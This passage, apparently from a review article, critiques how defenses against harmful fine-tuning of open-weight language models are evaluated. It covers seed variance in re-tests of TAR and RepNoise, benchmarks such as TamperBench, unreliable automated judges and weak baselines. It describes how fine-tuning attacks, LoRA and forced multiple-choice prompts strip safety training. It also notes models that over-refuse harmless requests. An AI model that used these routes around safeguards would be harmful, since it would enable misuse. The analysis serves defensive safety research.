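Re-tests of TAR also gave results that varied with the random seed. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. These figures were within the range over five seeds, but the most successful run of every attack exceeded 60%, compared with about 71% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without TAR. The developers' code was set to shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found that a software library could cancel the shuffling and override the chosen seed, so the developers may not have known that their runs contained no randomness.

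If an attack succeeds with 30% of seeds, a single run has a 70% chance of making the defense look successful, while five runs have an 83% chance of breaking it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). The RepNoise and TAR papers reported their results accurately, but one run per attack was far too little evidence for a claim about the worst case.

### Other trainers, settings and prompts

Qi and colleagues then replaced the inventors' training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face, keeping the same nominal settings. The attack on RepNoise became more reliable, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. This may be partly because the original code mistakenly trained the model to predict the prompt and the padding after each answer, as well as the answer itself, which probably weakened the attack.

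They also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in the data used for training and for the attack. When they built sets with no overlap, RepNoise again made no significant difference.

TAR was sensitive to small changes in the attack's settings. One new attack configuration differed from an original only in its learning-rate schedule and needed about the same amount of computation, but it succeeded much more consistently. Qi and colleagues noticed that TAR made the first few training steps unstable, with updates so large that they probably ruined the model in some runs. This would explain why the outcome depended so much on luck.

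Fine-tuning on the data that TAR's inventors had used to preserve harmless knowledge restored much of the biosecurity accuracy. A model can't relearn facts from text that doesn't contain them, so TAR seems to have hidden the dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back many of the harmful answers that RepNoise had suppressed, though its inventors hadn't claimed it would prevent this.

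TAR's first public version failed even without fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on the standard test, which gives the model a bare question and checks which of the four answer letters gets the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had either GPT-4o or people read the full answers, accuracy rose above 45%.

### A failure hidden by an average

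The TAR paper's own results already showed that fine-tuning with LoRA largely defeats the defense, and Qi and colleagues confirmed this. But the paper's main table reports the average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 26% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 28.8%, and the defense would look successful.

The 28 attacks also had limited variety, since 20 of them used the same data with different training settings. An average over such a list depends on how many versions of each attack the researchers happened to include. It is also a poor guide to what an attacker would do, because an attacker could just use LoRA.

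*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* nevertheless concludes that TAR is the first method to prove robust under the paper's tests. A narrower claim that excluded LoRA would have been easier to defend, though less useful. Qi and colleagues point out that makers of safes accept this kind of limit. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

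### The cost in utility

Qi and colleagues also tested TAR on more tasks than its inventors had. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Test | No defense | TAR, first version | TAR, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
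| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

TAR lowered the model's score by about 10 points on MMLU but by about 70 on GSM8K, so testing only on MMLU would understate the loss of capability. The drops probably differ because MMLU, as Qi and colleagues scored it, only requires the model to rank four letters, while mathematics and programming tests require it to write, and TAR's written output was often nonsense. The results slightly overstate TAR's performance, because its scores depended heavily on a small detail of prompt formatting and the table uses the better of two formats for each test.

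The last two rows show that the model became more willing to answer general harmful requests. Training against one kind of harm may have overwritten some of the model's original training to refuse other kinds. A company that adopted TAR to keep its model from helping with bioweapons could therefore have made the model less safe in other ways.

### How the inventors responded

TAR's developers released a corrected version in October 2024, after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the original. The developers explained that the data meant to preserve ordinary knowledge had accidentally included a lot of biology. At their request, Qi and colleagues used the corrected version for their main results, including the five-seed tests above.

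The correction fixed the problem with chat format, and accuracy stayed near 25% however the team asked the questions. But it made the model worse at harmless biology. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 simple questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that they were harmless. They then used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of each model's answers, which rises as text becomes less probable and less fluent. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for TAR's first version and 16.4 for the corrected one.

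Qi and colleagues cooperated with both teams throughout, and checked with them that the methods had been implemented correctly. They thank Rosati, Tamirisa and two other members of the TAR team for feedback, and the TAR team thanks five of the re-testers in its own paper for useful discussions. This cooperation makes it less likely that the poor results came from misunderstanding the methods, a common worry when outsiders test a defense.

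### Seed variation in later papers

More recent work confirms that RepNoise's results vary a lot between seeds. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares it with the paper's own method, BECON. With one seed, RepNoise had the lower harmful score under two of the attack configurations, so the researchers ran those two again with more seeds:

| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
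|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A, RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| Configuration A, BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Configuration B, RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Configuration B, BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise won only with the first seed. BECON was far more consistent, and its worst run was much better than RepNoise's worst in both configurations. But RepNoise has a slightly lower mean in configuration B, so the ranking depends on whether we care about typical or worst results.

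The paper deserves credit for reporting this, but it repeated only the two configurations in which its own method had lost. BECON's wins over RepNoise in the same set of tests are still based on one seed, and some of them might also have reversed if repeated. A fair check would have repeated both wins and losses.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two training runs of the same defense with identical settings. They scored 72.0 and 81.0 on the paper's combined measure, where higher is better. Booster scored 82.0, so the new defense would have looked either clearly worse than Booster or about equal to it, depending on which run was reported. The refusal rates compared in the paper came from only ten answers per model, and the paper lists a larger test set and more seeds as the first changes to make.

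These two versions differed partly because the researchers trained the defense from scratch each time. Qi and colleagues repeated only the attack, running it five times on the same defended weights, so they couldn't tell whether a RepNoise model trained with another seed would have been stronger or weaker than the released one.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) extends the re-testing from two defenses to six. It varies only how much training the attacker does, keeping the attack's data and objective fixed. The attack isn't adapted to any particular defense, so the erosion the paper reports must come from the additional training.

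### TamperBench

Detailed re-tests of a few defenses can't show how the whole field compares. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test for this. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a built-in defense, and for these they used the weights released by the defenses' inventors.

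Each model underwent nine attacks. Two used only harmless data, to represent a user who weakens a model's safety by accident. Six used various kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's input representations without changing its weights. For every attack except the last, which was too resource-intensive to repeat, software tried 40 combinations of settings on each model. This kept a defense from looking stronger because of poorly chosen attack settings, as long as the search found better ones.

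Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They then discarded any attack that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its value before the attack. They reported the most harmful of the remaining attacks.

This limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant but useless. For example, unrestricted fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. After such a drop, a model might agree to every harmful request but give little useful help.

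Every model failed, with the worst attack on each producing a score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and a smaller test on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave scores of 0.88 and 0.93. Most of the five defenses made little difference. The best-known exception, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

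Hossain and colleagues also implemented seven defenses themselves and applied each to three models, mostly with the original papers' settings. With Booster and three other defenses, the average under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine eliminated most of the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy and still left them harmful.

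Some of these failures may be due more to the implementation than to the defense. The team had checked its versions against earlier results, and Booster and T-Vaccine worked as expected on Llama-2. But the team found no benefit from RSN-Tune in these checks, even with the inventors' code, and it had to change important settings for two other defenses. CTRL's damage to Llama also appeared when the team trained on similar data without CTRL's special method, so the training recipe probably caused it.

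### Whose utility the cap protects

TAR's lower score looks much less impressive given how much TAR hurt the model's general performance. Before any attack, the undefended model scored about 0.45 on MMLU-Pro and the TAR version about 0.18. Guessing would give about 0.10, because most questions have ten options. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR version still scored only 0.24 when another language model graded the answers more generously.

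The 10% limit doesn't catch this, because it applies to the attacker's damage and not to the defense's. Let u be a model's MMLU-Pro accuracy before the attack and u′ its accuracy afterwards. An attack counts if

u′ ≥ 0.9 × u.

The attacker has to keep accuracy above 0.405 on the undefended model but only above 0.162 on the TAR model. The formula doesn't compare the TAR model with the undefended one, so a defense can lose any amount of utility without failing the test. If the attacker's 10% limit had also applied to defenses, TAR would have failed before the first attack.

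The limit is also hard to apply to a badly damaged model. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, of which the TAR model answered about 100 correctly. A 10% loss is only about 10 questions, compared with 25 for the undefended model. An attack on TAR could easily stay within the limit or exceed it by chance, although using the same questions before and after the attack should reduce the noise.

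TAR probably provided some real protection. After malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused only 10%. But StrongREJECT also gives lower scores to vague or incoherent answers, so part of the improvement may reflect a less capable model. Hossain and colleagues report TAR's large loss of utility but leave readers to combine it with the safety scores.

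### One score for safety and utility

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tried to combine the two. They measured safety and capability at regular intervals during an attack, multiplied them at each point and averaged the result:

score = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt.

Here t is the training step and T is the length of the attack. Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score corresponds to the area under the curve of safety times capability. Because the two are multiplied, a model that is safe but useless scores poorly.

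Measuring safety throughout the attack shows when a defense fails, which a single measurement at the end would miss. A defense that holds for 400 fine-tuning steps forces the attacker to do more work than one that fails after 50, even if both models end up equally unsafe.

TAR came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its capability averaged only 0.144. Its safety averaged 0.917, which means it answered just 8.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Presumably many of its answers weren't valid choices, and the formula counted them as safe. If all the tests had four options, a model that guessed on every question would have a safety of about 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, giving a score of about 0.19, higher than either score reported for TAR.

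Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that another defense, latent adversarial training (LAT), outperformed the undefended model, by 0.321 to 0.316. This difference of 0.005 is too small to mean much, because changing one training setting in a separate check moved the undefended model's score by 0.022. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of LAT, because the LAT model was based on Llama 3 and the undefended one was Llama 3.1.

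The highest score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which had none of these defenses. A model can score well because it never learned much about biology, so the score doesn't isolate what a defense adds. Different combinations of safety and capability can also produce the same score. Safety of 0.9 and capability of 0.35 give the same product as safety of 0.5 and capability of 0.63, but a developer might find only one of these acceptable. Averaging over time can also obscure the point when the model is most dangerous, which is when an attacker would stop training and keep it.

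### Default and tuned defenses

Researchers who propose a defense often test competing defenses with their default settings, which may suit a different model. Hossain and colleagues checked how much this matters for Booster and a simplified version of TAR. Neither defense worked against the full attack, so they also created a weaker attack with less training and mostly harmless data.

For each of three models, the researchers found the most effective version of the weak attack on the undefended model, then searched for the defense settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the tuned defense, to test whether it resisted more than the one attack it had been tuned against.

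Under the weak attack, tuned Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Tuning the simplified TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the defenses' harm to MMLU-Pro scores in five of six cases. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the loss shrank from 14 points to 8.

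None of this helped against the strong attack, which produced scores of at least 0.82 with every defense, tuned or not. A researcher who ran only that attack would have concluded that Booster does nothing and that tuning makes no difference. The strong attack lacked what clinical trial researchers call assay sensitivity, because it could not distinguish effective defenses from ineffective ones in this comparison. *INSEP* (2026) had the same problem and left harmful fine-tuning out of its main tests because every defense it tried scored within 0.07 of the undefended model.

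The experiment also shows how a published comparison can mislead when it uses a greatly simplified version of a rival defense. The simplified TAR came from the code for T-Vaccine, another defense. It simulates one step of an attack at a time, whereas the original simulates 64, so beating it would be weak evidence that a defense could beat the original.

### Failure under attack and benefit in ordinary use

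Qi and colleagues changed very little at a time, so they could show why a published result did not hold in their tests. Because they used RepNoise's own code, weights and data, only the order of the examples could explain the difference between runs. But two case studies are too few to rank defenses in general. TamperBench can compare many defenses under similar conditions, but this requires moving them to new models and attacks, so when a defense fails it is harder to tell whether the method, the settings or the new implementation was responsible.

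The studies still agree about worst-case claims, even though one team found its attacks by changing seeds and the other by searching through settings, because a single successful attack within the stated limits refutes such a claim. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues that found a similar pattern elsewhere. Defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but in outside tests the best defenses last only several hundred.

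*TamperBench* isn't completely independent of the methods it tests. Two of its authors helped invent CRL, one of the defenses, and another worked on LAT. An abstract of *TamperBench*, apparently from an earlier version, described Triplet as a leading defense, and Triplet seems to be another name for CRL. The published version drops this verdict and reports that CRL did no better under malicious attacks than an undefended model, with both averaging 0.85. The team's willingness to publish a result against its own members' method is reassuring, but the change also shows how easily a ranking can shift as a benchmark develops.

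With harmless data, however, CRL's average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. This may benefit ordinary users, but TamperBench doesn't measure that directly, because it searches for the most damaging training settings even when the data is harmless. A user who wants a better customer-service model would have no reason to do that. Qi and colleagues' tests with harmless data have a similar limitation, because they chose datasets that earlier work had found especially damaging.

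A defense could therefore fail all of these tests and still help ordinary users. The re-tests also leave out most of the defenses ordinary users and providers might choose. TamperBench's seven defense implementations all act before release, so it provides no evidence about methods such as SafeLoRA, SaLoRA, Lisa and AsFT, which a provider could apply to every customer's model.

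## How the choice of safety measure changes the verdict

Vishnubhotla and colleagues re-tested SafeLoRA under conditions closer to ordinary use, with harmless data and standard training settings. They found that how safe a model seemed, and how well the defense seemed to work, depended heavily on how they measured safety.

They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, on five datasets. These were Alpaca, GSM8K, ARC, Science10k (science questions with worked answers) and BoolQ (questions answered "true" or "false"). For every model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings and saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after each of five epochs, which produced 400 checkpoints before SafeLoRA's repairs.

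The safety test had 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections, including SORRY-Bench. Llama Guard 3 judged whether the answers were harmful. For some models, the researchers also used SORRY-Bench's own evaluator, which judges whether an answer complies with the request.

### Incoherent answers

After training on ARC, a Qwen model gave one-letter answers, many of which Llama Guard marked as unsafe. Similarly, after training on BoolQ, Llama-8B answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder. Among the Qwen-4B checkpoints, harmfulness scores rose with perplexity, so the least fluent models looked the most dangerous.

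This can make a defense look better than it is. Qwen-4B's harmful score rose from 27.01% to 48.74% after LoRA training on ARC, while the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint scored 4.48%, a 91% reduction from the LoRA score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed that SafeLoRA also kept the Llama models more coherent on ARC and BoolQ. If it did the same for Qwen, part of the reduction came from fewer one-letter answers.

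Judge errors don't cancel out in a comparison if they depend on how each model writes. Let h be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. Then

measured score = s × h + f × (1 − h).

Suppose 5% of answers are harmful with or without a defense, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful ones. It also wrongly flags 8% of the undefended model's harmless answers, because many are garbled, but only 2% of the defended model's. The measured rate of harmful answers is then 12.1% without the defense and 6.4% with it. The defense seems to nearly halve the harm, but it only kept the model fluent, which reduced the judge's false alarms.

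Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that "safe" is a more appropriate label for a one-letter answer. Such an answer doesn't help anyone with bad intentions, but the same rule would give a collapse-trap defense a perfect score. A separate category for incoherent answers is better. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues used two judges to sort answers from 138 fine-tuned models into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. The judge prompt in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has a further category for garbled answers that also contain something harmful. Even with such a category, researchers need to report how many answers were incoherent.

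Measuring perplexity takes little compute and can identify garbled text, but it won't detect fluent answers that don't address the request. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a model that responded to a request for political insults with a bland remark about the economy, which the SORRY-Bench evaluator counted as compliance.

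Researchers could also rewrite the harmful prompts as multiple-choice questions, the format of most of Gringras's test, so that a model trained on ARC can answer them normally. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest this, but they also cite evidence that a forced choice can bypass a model's refusals, so researchers would have to test the original model in the same format.

### Refusals and harmful content

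Compliance and harmfulness can lead to different conclusions even when answers are fluent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the two measures on models trained on Alpaca, which were unlikely to give incoherent answers. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something harmless, such as general information and a warning. The measures agreed more closely in larger models. In Llama-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. The researchers suspect that small models' answers are less coherent and harder to judge, so some of this disagreement may be measurement error.

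Fraser and colleagues found a different mismatch when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. The fine-tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, but some of their answers were more abusive than any the team saw from the original, including a threat to kill someone for voting. Anyone who tracked only refusals would have recorded an improvement in safety.

Harmful content is usually a better primary measure than refusals because it is closer to what a defense should prevent. Refusals can be a secondary measure. Even together, they are not enough, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on both.

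A comparison therefore also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 of them, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticize defense papers for often testing general abilities but not needless refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used XSTest's 200 harmful prompts but not its harmless ones. One of their SafeLoRA checkpoints had a harmful score of 2.50%, about half the original model's 5.11%, but we can't tell whether it also refused more harmless requests.

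### Which harmful prompts

The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on the benchmark. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-8B on GSM8K and used Llama Guard to judge its answers to all four collections. By the last epoch, the harmful score was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on 500 prompts from BeaverTails. A researcher who used only one of these two benchmarks could have concluded that fine-tuning made the model safer or less safe, depending on which one they chose.

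These results are averages over the four LoRA settings, and the paper doesn't test whether the differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o picked the 500 prompts as clearly harmful, but the researchers agreed with its classifications on only 78 of a sample of 100 prompts they checked by hand.

Pooling the collections makes the result depend on their sizes. BeaverTails supplied 1,200 of the 1,840 prompts and SORRY-Bench only 440. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the harmful score by 3 points on SORRY-Bench and raises it by 2 points on BeaverTails. The score rises by 0.7 points if these 1,640 prompts are pooled, but falls by 0.5 points if each source gets equal weight. Researchers should choose the prompts and their weights in advance and also report each collection separately.

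### Two accounts of SafeLoRA

Vishnubhotla and colleagues had many checkpoints of each model to choose from. For LoRA they reported the most accurate one. For SafeLoRA they reported both the most accurate and the safest. Llama-8B gave these results on GSM8K:

| Llama-8B on GSM8K | Accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.94% | 5.11% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.46% | 6.93% |
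| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.78% | 3.18% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.73% | 2.50% |

The verdict on SafeLoRA depends on which checkpoint a researcher picks. At the most accurate checkpoint, SafeLoRA more than halves the harmful score, and the model answers nine fewer of the 1,319 mathematics questions correctly. At the safest checkpoint, SafeLoRA removes most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The harmful score there is only 0.68 points lower than at the most accurate checkpoint, a difference of roughly a dozen answers in 1,840, but accuracy is 18 points lower.

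The choice of rule also matters across the paper's 16 combinations of model and task. With the most accurate checkpoints, SafeLoRA had a lower harmful score than LoRA in 11 of the 16, and its accuracy was an average of 0.5 points lower. With the safest checkpoints, it had a lower harmful score in 15, and its accuracy was an average of 3.9 points lower.

On Qwen-8B trained on Science10k, SafeLoRA was less accurate and less safe than LoRA, whether we choose its most accurate checkpoint or its safest. LoRA had an accuracy of 77.73% and a harmful score of 5.71%. SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint had an accuracy of 75.93% and a harmful score of 9.74%, and its safest had 67.80% and 6.57%. But on the same dataset, SafeLoRA made Qwen-4B safer and slightly more accurate.

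Vishnubhotla and colleagues' figures for Llama-8B only partly support their statement that SafeLoRA improved the Llama models' safety but consistently lowered their capability. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint had a higher harmful score than LoRA on Science10k (6.72% against 3.62%) and on BoolQ (10.02% against 7.78%). On ARC, it was exactly as accurate as LoRA.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers didn't report LoRA's safest checkpoint, which might have been nearly as safe as SafeLoRA's at a similar accuracy. They also seem to have used the same questions to select and evaluate checkpoints, so the best of 20 checkpoints probably scored well partly by luck. They didn't report repeating any training run with a new seed.

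Some of the accuracy gains may come from learning the answer format. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-8B scored 23.73% on Science10k, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions like the paper's example. The researchers acknowledge that small differences in format may have lowered some scores. A defense could therefore appear to block learning when it only stops the model from adopting the expected format.

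The paper's main recommendation still makes sense. Researchers should choose training settings by performance on a specific task, as customers do, instead of picking them arbitrarily. For ordinary use, this favors the most accurate checkpoint, because few customers run a safety test. A provider that tests every model for safety might prefer the safest checkpoint above a minimum accuracy. Whichever rule researchers choose, they should state it in advance, apply it to every method, and select checkpoints on questions that don't count toward the final scores.

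### Temperature and repeated answers

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and its temperature setting controls how much. At temperature 0 it always chooses the most probable word, which makes a test easier to repeat. Beyer and colleagues report that this is the most common setting in safety research, but most chatbots run at higher temperatures.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, with five seeds each, and tested them on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. Average compliance was higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0 for the Llama models, while Mistral showed no clear difference. The Llama models' ranges across seeds overlapped, so a team using one seed might have found the opposite. In the most extreme case, compliance at temperature 0.7 ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds for the same training recipe.

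When the team tested a single model five times at temperature 0.7, results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Asked for abuse of Asian students, one fine-tuned model produced a rebuke in one run and the abuse in another. The paper describes the starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to versions without instruction tuning. If the team used those versions, the results are weaker evidence about how aligned models lose safety, but still useful evidence about noise.

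In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four models that had no further fine-tuning, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different labels across the 20 answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single answer matched the label based on repeated answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

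These changes matter more for a claim about the worst case than for an average over hundreds of prompts, where many of them cancel out. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) warns that three or fewer answers per prompt can make a model look safer than it is. If a model has a 2% chance of answering a request harmfully, testing one answer will usually miss the problem, but a user who tries ten times has an 18% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

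A higher temperature doesn't always raise the harmful score. Larsen found the lowest compliance at temperature 1 and suggests that the answers may have become less coherent. Researchers should test at the temperature users will have and check whether the answers are coherent.

### Checking the judge

An automated judge can change which of two models looks safer, or whether the difference looks real. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. The automated judge put o1's safety at 87.5% and Claude's at 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human raters put them at 92% and 90%, a difference that was not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge underrated both models, but Claude by much more. The p-values are rough because Beyer and colleagues read the automated scores off a chart and treated the two sets of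 answers as independent.

The same study also compared two common judges on about 5.3 million answers from 25 models. The judges' results differed by up to 24 points for some models and 25 points for some attacks. Without human labels, the study couldn't establish which judge was right.

Fine-tuning is likely to make such errors worse because it changes how a model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different answer style could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In Cao and colleagues' study, the two judges agreed on 98.7% of answers from models trained with LoRA but only 93.3% after full fine-tuning, which made the answers less fluent. The study had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

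The instructions given to a judge also matter. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. In its tests, GPT-4o used a 1-to-5 rating prompt from earlier research on fine-tuning and gave an average of 4.66 to replies that only repeated the harmful request, but 4.01 to one type of harmful answer. The test focuses on difficult cases, so such errors may be rarer in ordinary answers.

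High agreement between judges can also be misleading when most answers are safe. If two judges each flag 5% of answers at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Chance-corrected measures equal 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge answers in several languages. One judge gave matching safety labels to translations of the same advice 98.67% of the time, but its corrected agreement was 0.09. Judgments were generally more reliable for violence and other obvious harms than for subjects such as financial advice.

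Researchers should therefore name the judge, including its version and prompt, and check it on answers from the models they are comparing. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand. A check that size would expose a judge that fails on one-letter replies, but it gives only a rough error rate. If the judge is wrong about 5 of 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If the harmful score is near 5%, a random sample of 100 would also contain only about five flagged answers, so researchers should check extra flagged ones. The sample should include answers from every method, and the checkers shouldn't know which method produced each answer.

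Cao and colleagues offer a possible supplement that needs no judge. A signal in the models' internal activations ranked the fine-tuned versions of each model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened. But its level wasn't comparable between models, and a defense that alters activations might change the signal without changing the answers.

Beyer and colleagues also present the case against demanding too much precision. Larger tests cost more, automated judges are the only practical option at scale, and even a small test can detect a large effect. This argument is reasonable for very large effects, such as Antibody's on its classification and mathematics tasks. It is much less convincing for SafeLoRA on Llama-8B, where the difference from LoRA was only 3.75 points with one rule and 4.43 with the other. A modest difference in how often the judge wrongly flags each model's answers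 could account for most of that.

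## Which comparators a new defense should face

A defense can also look effective because its inventors trained the undefended model badly. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. Without any defense, the model answered 15.96% of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests when trained with settings from earlier research, but only 4.62% when trained with better settings.

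### Ordinary fine-tuning done well

The better settings made training steadier by using a lower learning rate, larger batches of examples and updates that each combined several batches. Kim and colleagues also trained for more epochs so that the model still learned the task. They measured utility with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o grades answers to general instructions from 1 to 10.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful score, Dolly | MT-Bench, Dolly | Harmful score, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Alpaca |
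|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | 0.58% | 3.81 | 2.31% | 4.16 |

A-GEM adjusts each update so that it doesn't work against a stored set of safety examples. On Dolly, a new defense could cut the default harmful score by 70% and still do no better than choosing sensible settings. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA had a similar effect, with a harmful score of 3.72%.

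The harmful scores in the table come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list. Some of the phrases are clear signs of refusal, but the list also includes "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". An answer that explained how to commit a crime and mentioned that it was illegal would count as safe, while a refusal in unlisted words would count as harmful. GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, put the first three rows in the same order, averaging 1.59, 1.34 and 1.02 on Dolly. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

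Tuning was much less effective against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around refusals, the harmful score fell only from 57.50% to 48.85%. The tuned model also scored lower on complex harmless requests, 74.8 compared with 80.5. On AdvBench, tuning cut the score from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3, so a defense has more harm left to prevent with these two models.

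Weight averaging reduced those two scores further, to 3.08% and 1.54%. At each training step, the method updates a running average of the model's weights:

averageₜ = η × averageₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) × weightsₜ.

The weight average starts from the original model, and a larger η should keep it closer to that model. Kim and colleagues got the best balance of safety and utility with η = 0.25. But at that value, the original weights would make up less than 0.1% of the average after five steps, so the result should be almost identical to ordinary fine-tuning. The published formula doesn't seem to explain such a large drop in harm. The code may have pulled the weights back toward the original model in some other way, and anyone using weight averaging as a comparator should first check what the code did.

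Customers may not find the safer settings, because they tune for their own tasks. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which is largely by the same team as DataShield, fine-tuned three models on seven tasks with learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate usually gave better accuracy but caused a much larger loss of safety. An undefended run tuned only for accuracy shows what these customers would get. A run tuned for both accuracy and safety is already a low-effort defense, and researchers should treat it as one.

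Some published defenses may barely improve on ordinary fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library of defenses from different stages and compares those that act during fine-tuning with an undefended run of the same number of steps. Seven methods, including Lisa, AsFT and TAR, hardly beat the undefended run and didn't carry over to other model families. Each result comes from one seed, and TAR was designed to resist attackers, so this is only weak evidence against any particular method.

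### Mixing in safety examples

Another defense that takes little effort is to add harmful requests with safe replies to the training data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 such examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. With 500 to 1,000 examples, LLaMA-7B gave far fewer harmful answers and did about as well as before on general tests. With 2,000, it responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

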